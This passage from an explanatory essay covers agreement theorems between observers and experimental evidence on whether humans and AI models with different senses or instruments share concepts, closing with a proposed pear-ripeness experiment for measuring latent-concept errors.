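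Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that for every model in which people are sure what the signals mean, some arbitrarily small amount of doubt leads to lasting disagreement. Whether agreement survives depends on the form of the doubt. In a standard class of models, agreement is fragile if the probability of signal rates falls slowly as they become more extreme, as under a Pareto distribution, but survives if it falls as fast as under a normal distribution. When the doubt is small, the two people's beliefs can come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate.

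It is often reasonable to doubt the data. For example, traces of nuclear material at three sites in a country would suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building would suggest a faulty test.

### Exchanging probabilities

Two people who disagree because they have different private data can try to resolve the disagreement by talking. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen completely different things. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

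*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two people can come to agree on a probability through conversation. One person states their probability, the other revises theirs in response and states it, and they continue in turn. If each could have made only finitely many different observations, they agree after a finite number of steps.

An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives a small example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads. The conversation then goes like this:

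1. Abigail says that the coin favours heads with a probability of 90 percent. Benjamin already thought so too.
2. Benjamin infers that Abigail saw heads. She may have seen the same flip, which would tell him nothing new, or the other flip, which would be further evidence. If the coin favours heads, the chance that both of them see heads is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.855. If it favours tails, the chance is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.055.
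3. His new probability is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.055), or about 94 percent. He announces it, Abigail makes the same inference about him, and they agree.

Both observers ended up with higher numbers than they started with, so they didn't compromise. Each treated the other's number as evidence of what the other had seen. The review's author doubts that people can do this reliably, and found that in practice they reach agreement mainly by sharing the observations themselves.

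A long conversation between rational people can look irrational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct one in which two people each say 25 percent twice and then 75 percent. Each repetition rules out observations that would have made the speaker certain, until the remaining possibilities favor the opposite conclusion. They prove that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two rational people, as long as neither contradicts the other's claim of complete certainty. A transcript of probabilities therefore can't show whether a human and an AI are reasoning well.

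The number of messages has a limit. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites Scott Aaronson's result that two people with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no matter how many states the world could be in. A short calculation explains why. Suppose Alice says a, and Bob takes this into account and says b. In cases where they give these two numbers, the event happens with frequency b, so replacing a with b lowers the expected squared error by

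(a − b)²

If the two observers' estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message removes at least δε² of error. For a yes-or-no event, the error starts at ¼ or less, so there can be at most 1/(4δε²) such messages. To agree within 10 percentage points 95 percent of the time, the observers need at most about 500 messages.

The common prior is a strong assumption for a human and an AI. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof also relies on assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates it by the standard rule. A human can't easily confirm either about an AI.

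### Agreement without shared knowledge

Suppose Alice sees one fair coin flip and Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the two match. Whatever side each of them sees, both put the probability of a match at one half. They agree as soon as they share these probabilities, but learn nothing from them. If they told each other which side came up, both would know the answer. Similarly, a human who saw one switch for the staircase light and an AI that saw the other could agree on the probability that the light is on without learning whether it is.

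Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare. For a randomly chosen prior, a single step of the conversation gives the same answer as sharing all the data, with probability 1. The online review illustrates this with dice. Two people who each roll a fair die learn nothing about the other's roll by exchanging their probabilities that the rolls match. If the six faces instead have six different probabilities, ranging from 16.4 to 17.0 percent, each person's stated probability reveals their exact roll.

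That only works if they state very precise probabilities. If they round to the nearest 5 percent, every roll leads to the same announcement. Mailath and Samuelson (2020) also point out, in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, that when someone has observed several continuous quantities, a single number usually can't reveal them all. An AI with a thousand sensors has this problem whenever it reports one probability.

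For the exchange to work, both parties must also be able to ask the same question. In Aumann's theorem, an event is a set of states from a list that both people use. As the spreadsheet objection implies, a human with no variable for a pine's species can't give a probability that the tree is a whitebark, so the conversation can't begin.

### People who think in different variables

Mailath and Samuelson relax part of this requirement. In their model, two people consider the same event but explain it with different variables. One financial analyst may predict a share price from a company's debts and sales, while another uses only past prices. Each person's probabilities are correct given the variables in their own model, and each person treats all other variables as irrelevant.

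The two observers exchange probabilities as in the 1982 conversation, but neither has to understand how the other reasons. Each can check a record of past cases to see what values their own variables took when the other stated a particular probability. This makes the model a better fit for a human listening to an AI with unfamiliar sensors.

People with different models can learn from each other and still disagree. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, an event happens if at least two of four yes-or-no variables are "yes". Alice's model contains all four variables. She has seen two of them, both "yes", so she is certain that the event will happen. Bob's model contains only the last two. He has seen that one of them is "no", and he infers from Alice's certainty that the other is "yes". This raises his probability from 44 to 62.5 percent. It stays there because his model cannot represent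 the rest of what Alice knows.

Another example, restated here using a pump, shows that the truth need not lie between two such opinions. The pump has two valves, each open half the time, independently of the other. The human sees valve A and considers only that valve relevant. The AI does the same with valve B. The table gives the probability that the pump fails according to the human, the AI, and someone who considers both valves.

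| Valve A | Valve B | Human | AI | Both valves considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 50% | 56% | 88% |
| Closed | Open | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| Open | Closed | 56% | 56% | 25% |
| Open | Open | 56% | 50% | 88% |

The conversation does not change their opinions, because each has already seen everything they consider relevant. In two of the four rows, they agree exactly and are badly wrong. No average of their opinions is right in any row. Mailath and Samuelson prove that such cases always exist if people divide the relevant variables among themselves without overlap and all combinations of values can occur.

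Giving one party more data can make the other's beliefs worse. In a third example, Alice can infer a useful variable from Bob's number, which gives her the correct probability half the time. When Bob also observes a second variable, Alice can infer that variable from his number but can no longer infer the first, and she never gets the correct probability. Similarly, extra sensors could make an AI's forecasts less informative to a human who hears only the forecasts.

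The model assumes that people never add variables, however often their predictions fail. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study of 75 professional forecasters of US inflation, who updated their predictions much as the model describes and kept disagreeing. But a human who noticed the pump's failures could start to monitor valve B.

Mailath and Samuelson also prove some encouraging results. If two people's models give highly correlated predictions, they almost always end up with similar beliefs. In the extreme case, the models share no variables, but their variables always move together, so they are the same model expressed in different variables. A human with a mercury thermometer and an AI with an infrared sensor could be close to this case. Beliefs also converge as the models come to share more of the important variables, even if each person has seen very little data. In a large, varied group,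 the average belief comes close to the truth if enough members have good models and their statements reveal the relevant data. These people can have different data, but they need a common way of interpreting it.

### Learning from a track record

Recent work in computer science studies predictors that talk to each other and improve with experience. In *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), Alice and Bob see different features of the same case each day and exchange predictions of that day's outcome for a fixed number of rounds. Each can use their own features, the other's predictions and all past outcomes. The related *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) studies a human and a model whose daily conversation can stop as soon as they agree. It compares how useful their predictions are before and after they talk.

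Past outcomes can partly replace a common prior. The calculation behind the limit of 500 messages requires only that each new prediction be calibrated given the one before it. For instance, on days when Alice says 60 percent and Bob answers 40, the event should happen 40 percent of the time. Anyone can check this against the record without knowing either party's prior or understanding their sensors. If Alice and Bob meet this condition in every round, then on 95 percent of days they come within 10 points of each other after at most about 500 messages that day.

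Two messages are sometimes enough for a human and an AI to agree. Suppose the outcome is the average of their two readings, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The human reads 0.6 and, expecting 0.5 from the AI, predicts 0.55. The AI reads 0.2. It has learned from experience how the human's predictions relate to outcomes, so it predicts 0.4, which is correct. The human has learned to trust such answers and adopts the AI's prediction.

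If the outcome is whether two fair coins match, however, a track record doesn't help. Both parties predict 50 percent every day, so both are perfectly calibrated, but neither improves. Calibration therefore leads to agreement, but how much the parties learn depends on how their features combine to produce the outcome.

### From one question to all of them

The uniqueness theorem requires the agents to agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing on the probability of one event. For example, Alice and Bob might each see their own coin and agree that the chance of a match is 50 percent. Alice is certain how her coin landed and Bob isn't, so if the two coins are the observables, Alice and Bob have very different distributions over them.

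*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* sets out a framework in which any number of agents, human or artificial, must agree within ε on each of M quantities, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The framework doesn't assume a common prior, because people can't expect an AI to start with the same prior as every human on every task.

Even with a common prior, agreeing on a whole distribution may take a long time. Let K be the number of possible combinations of X₁ and X₂, and suppose each message states the probabilities of all K. The squared errors now add up to at most 1 at the start, and the same calculation shows that the agents come within a total variation distance of t, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most about

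K / (4δt²) messages

For two yes-or-no observables, K is 4, and with t = 0.03 and δ = 0.05 the limit is about 22,000 messages. If the AI's latent mediates perfectly, the Fano limit implies that this much agreement would leave at most 0.22 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept that both observables reveal perfectly. For the two crate labels with 256 values each, K is 65,536, and the limit rises to about 360 million messages of 65,536 numbers each. Real conversations may be far shorter, but sending the raw data would usually be easier for rich observables.

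Only two of these methods can produce the agreement that the theorem requires. Agents can watch the same stream until their forecasts merge, or they can start from a common prior and discuss every combination of values. Both methods require the human to have variables for the AI's observables, so neither helps with sensors whose readings mean nothing to the human. Aumann's theorem for a single event, Mailath and Samuelson's exchanges and the daily prediction protocols yield agreement about one question at most. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a tank will overheat, but it doesn't show that the AI's latent contains the concept of temperature.

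## What is found when observers have different senses or instruments

Whether an AI's latent is guaranteed to contain a human concept depends on how many separate parts of the AI's data reveal that concept. The experiments below show which concepts people and models can learn from more than one source of data, though none of them measures mediation or redundancy in bits.

### Animals and colours without sight

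People blind from birth live in the same world as sighted people and speak the same languages, but receive no visual data. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated these shares between the groups. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, on a scale where a feature scores close to 1 if everyone gives the same brief description.

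| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed less about animals' colour than about any other part of their appearance. They should have agreed most about colour if blind people learned what animals look like mainly from descriptions. Kim and her co-authors conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a land mammal. Asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot.

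Redundancy would explain this pattern. An animal's kind is good evidence of its shape, so people can learn the shape either by looking or from general knowledge about animals. Kind is weak evidence of colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. When sighted people sorted animals by colour, their piles had a correlation of only 0.03 with how closely the animals are related, compared with 0.45 when they sorted by shape. Someone who can't see has as little evidence of an animal's colour as someone without DNA readings has of a pine's species.

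Even for size and shape, general knowledge conveys only the broad differences. The blind and sighted groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. Individuals also differed more than the group averages show. When participants sorted by colour, a single blind person's piles had an average correlation of 0.12 with the sighted group's, compared with 0.53 for a single sighted person's.

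Newer studies also find both similarities and differences. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* finds that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge but differ on the details, most of all for animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind people's brains have the usual specialised networks for living things, even though blind and sighted people disagree more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are.

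People can learn some facts about colour without seeing it. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half the objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual. The researchers used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group. The other sighted participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the reference group's, and the blind participants' estimates 0.59. Both groups' estimates closely followed separate ratings of how much colour helps each object do its job, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

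An object's purpose gives blind people evidence of how colourful it is, though not always of which colour it is. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports on an experiment in which blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but the two groups made similar inferences about the colours of real and invented objects.

Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a version of GPT-4 that had learned only from text. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both the blind and the sighted participants. They also looked at differences within matched pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book has than the manual. On these differences, GPT-4 correlated at 0.60 with blind participants and 0.23 with sighted ones. This might mean that learners who depend on language come to resemble each other, but with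 30 pairs the margins of error on the two figures overlap.

Blind people have touch and hearing, and they talk to sighted people all their lives. An AI that learned only from unfamiliar sensors would have fewer ways to learn the same concepts, so these results probably overstate how much its concepts would overlap with ours.

### Two kinds of colour vision

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared people whose eyes respond differently to the same light. Online, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly red-green, judged how different two colours looked, with pairs drawn from a set of 93. The researchers pooled the judgments of 128 people at a time into a map of the distances between colours. They then tried to match the colours on one group's map with those on another's by computer, using only the distances.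 They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison.

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances, in one example | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in top five | Uncertainty left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% | 2.4 bits |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% | 2.2 bits |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% | 6.5 bits |

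Guessing would put the right colour first 1.1 percent of the time and in the top five 5.4 percent of the time. The last column, calculated from the published matching rates, gives the total bits needed to say roughly where the right colour stands in the computer's ranking and then to pick it out from the candidates there. Naming one of 93 colours without help takes 6.5 bits, so matching across the two kinds of vision provided almost no information.

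The match can fail completely despite a correlation of 0.66, because a difference in a few distances can upset all of it. Suppose people with typical vision put red and green 9 units apart, red and blue 8, and green and blue 7. Colour-blind people give the same figures, except that they put red and green only 1 unit apart. Matching each colour with itself leaves a squared error of (9 − 1)² = 64. Matching the colour-blind group's red, green and blue with the typical group's green, blue and red leaves 6² + 1² + 1² = 38. A program that minimises the error would choose the second match and get every colour wrong.

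The two groups still have a good deal in common. They looked at the same 93 colours, and their judgments have a correlation of 0.66 when matched by colour. Matching the judgments without colour labels failed. A human and an AI with no paired records would face the same difficulty if one of them couldn't make a distinction that the other could.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), applied the method to GPT-4's colour judgments. GPT-4's judgments matched those of people with typical vision. When the method compared them with colour-blind people's judgments, it matched only one of the 93 colours correctly, even though the two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.67. GPT-4 has no eyes, and seems to have learned how colours look to most people from text those people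 wrote.

*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same kind of matching to compare how people judge materials by sight with how they describe them in words. As with the animals, the two maps agreed about broad categories, but the computer couldn't match individual items precisely.

### Language models and the senses

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features. Thousands of people had already rated these words for two standard collections. For each model and feature, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings were detectably less similar to a person's ratings than another person's were.

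| Type of feature | Example | Comparisons in which models did as well as people |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting the word is | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | How much one experiences it by smell | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much one uses the torso | 2 of 20 |

Text therefore seems to record how people feel about things better than what it is like to smell or handle them. All six successes in the last two rows came from GPT-4, which had also learned from images. Compared with the text-only GPT-3.5, it improved most on features that correlate with vision in human ratings. This correlation explained 70 percent of the variation in its improvement, but only 26 percent for a similar pair of Google models. The developers released few training details, so Xu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of images from other changes.

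These models are now old, and their ratings may understate what they had learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, published in August 2026, cites evidence that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves a model's ratings of sensory and motor features. This may be because the model already has much of the information and the examples teach it how people use the scale. But the examples are also human sensory data, so the improvement can't show that text alone was enough.

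Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts such as justice. In one experiment, the models gave free responses to each of 293 nouns, and the researchers sorted the responses into types, such as emotions, social situations and word associations. The mix of types had a correlation of at most 0.37 between any model and people, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

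The gap nearly closed when the researchers directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 aspects, such as emotion, colour and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against about 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models came closer. So the models had much of the information but didn't produce it unprompted. Blind people can show the same difference between having information and using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them.

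The direct ratings are more relevant to the uniqueness theorem, which concerns whether someone can compute a concept from the latent, not whether the AI uses it. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internals of Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret. Some features rose and fell with human ratings of sensory or social content. When the researchers strengthened these features, the model produced more answers of the corresponding type.

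### Molecules, materials and proteins

The language models learned from people's descriptions of the world, whereas models in chemistry and biology learn from data that human senses can't provide. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a line of text listing its atoms and bonds, and others take the position of every atom in space. They gave the models the same structures and checked whether structures that one model represented as similar were also represented as similar in another.

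Text-based and position-based models agreed more than the best pairs of vision and language models do. Models of protein sequences and models of protein shapes agreed almost twice as strongly as the best text-and-position pairs for small molecules. The researchers explain the agreement for small molecules by noting that those in the test were close to their resting shapes, so a list of atoms and bonds nearly determines where the atoms are. Each type of data then reveals most of what the other does, as redundancy requires. A molecule bent far from its resting shape would have the same text but different positions, so only the position-based model could detect the change.

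Models also grew more alike as they got better at predicting the energy of a material. But one family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well and still had little in common with the other accurate models.

On familiar types of material, the less accurate models differed from one another, and models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models that shared a design. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations were very similar. They agreed because they had all left out the same important information, which in the theory's terms means they had moved towards a constant.

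Edamadaka and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance, which can give a different score from model A to model B than from B to A. In its usual form, it finds each structure's nearest neighbour in A, then ranks that neighbour by closeness in B. If there are 1,000 structures and the average rank is 10, the score is twice 10 divided by 1,000, or 0.02. This is close to the minimum of zero, so A's representation nearly determines B's. If the average rank in the other direction is 300, the score is 0.6, and little about A's representation can be inferred from B's. An AI with finer sensors than ours should produce this kind of lopsided result. The measure can't detect information that both models lack, which is why the scores for the unfamiliar molecules looked so good.

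Other researchers have looked for individual concepts inside models of this kind. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The autoencoder turns the model's 2,560 internal numbers for each amino acid into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Agents built on GPT-5 labelled every feature, 2,984 of them as sites where other molecules attach and 1,189 as parts that speed up chemical reactions. According to *PairSAE* (2026), researchers have also found interpretable features in Evo 2, a model of genomes.

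Biologists know about such sites from laboratory experiments, while a sequence model can detect them from patterns that evolution has left across related proteins. If the labels are accurate, these are good examples of concepts that observers can reach with very different instruments. But GPT-5 learned its biology from people, so it will tend to describe an unfamiliar feature in familiar terms. The sequence model could therefore still have concepts of its own, even though every feature has a label. A stricter test would be to predict from the label alone where in a new protein the feature will be active.

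### A cue that doctors had overlooked

A human and an AI can also look at the same picture and notice different things. *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023) describes an experiment by Delavari and colleagues on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had never been able to tell a patient's sex from such photographs. The researchers used a neural network to find visible differences and then trained people to look for them. Before the training, the participants did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their scores improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

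The doctors could already see the cue and already had the concept of sex. They needed only a few lessons, and no new instrument, to learn from the network that another part of the body also indicates a person's sex.

A useful cue can still fall well short of redundancy. If half the patients are female, predicting sex correctly 80 percent of the time leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The network was also trained on photographs labeled with the patient's sex, and a network trained without those labels might not have represented sex at all.

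### How to measure the two errors

Similar representations don't show that mediation and redundancy hold. If two models represent every pear only by its weight, their representations are perfectly similar, but neither representation shows whether the pear is ripe. Dissimilar representations may still be translatable, because one latent may be a scrambled copy of another. None of these studies tested whether one view still helps to predict another once the model's internal numbers are known. Most of the models also learned from data that people selected, so their agreement may partly reflect the shared records that the critics emphasise.

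An experiment with pears could measure both errors. Suppose an AI receives an infrared scan of each pear and a reading of the gases it gives off. It learns to predict each from the other, without any human text or labels. The researchers pick the pears at random. People then taste 20,000 new pears, after the AI has taken its readings, and call each one ripe or unripe. The human concept is the verdict, R, and the two parts of the AI's data are a short summary of the scan, Y₁, and a short summary of the gas reading, Y₂. Short summaries are necessary because nobody can reliably estimate these errors for raw scans. The researchers use half of the tasted pears to train some simple predictors and the other half to test them:

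1. **Redundancy.** One predictor estimates the probability that a pear is ripe from Y₁ alone. Its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual verdict. Apart from sampling error, this can't be lower than H(R | Y₁), so it gives a cautious estimate of the redundancy error. A second predictor does the same with Y₂.
2. **Mediation.** One predictor forecasts Y₂ from the AI's internal numbers, M. Another forecasts it from M and Y₁ together. The second predictor's advantage, in bits, is an estimate of the mediation error I(Y₁; Y₂ | M).
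3. **The bound.** The sum of the three errors limits how much uncertainty about ripeness can remain once someone knows M.
4. **The check.** A last predictor estimates ripeness from M alone, and the researchers compare its score with the bound.

Suppose half the pears are ripe, and either summary gives the right verdict 98 percent of the time. Each redundancy error is then about 0.14 bits. If the mediation error is 0.05 bits, the bound is 0.33 bits, or about a third of the original uncertainty. With 10,000 test pears, the standard error of each redundancy score is about 0.008 bits, which is small enough.

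The mediation estimate is the weakest part of the test. It comes out too high if the first predictor makes poor use of M, and too low if the second misses a connection between the scan and the gas. The researchers should therefore try several kinds of predictor and test their method on artificial data for which they know the answer. Because the theorem has been proved, a score above 0.33 bits in the final check would mean that the researchers had underestimated an error or that the last predictor had failed to find a translation that exists.

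To test whether redundancy is the reason the concept survives, the researchers could train a second AI on mismatched data, pairing each scan with the gas reading from a different pear. Ripeness would no longer connect the two readings, so the AI wouldn't need to represent it. If its internal numbers still revealed ripeness as well as the first AI's, something other than redundancy must have preserved the concept. The researchers could also test a concept that only one instrument detects, such as a bruise that shows in the scan but doesn't affect the gas. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the bruise, so the result would show how often an AI keeps a concept it doesn't need.
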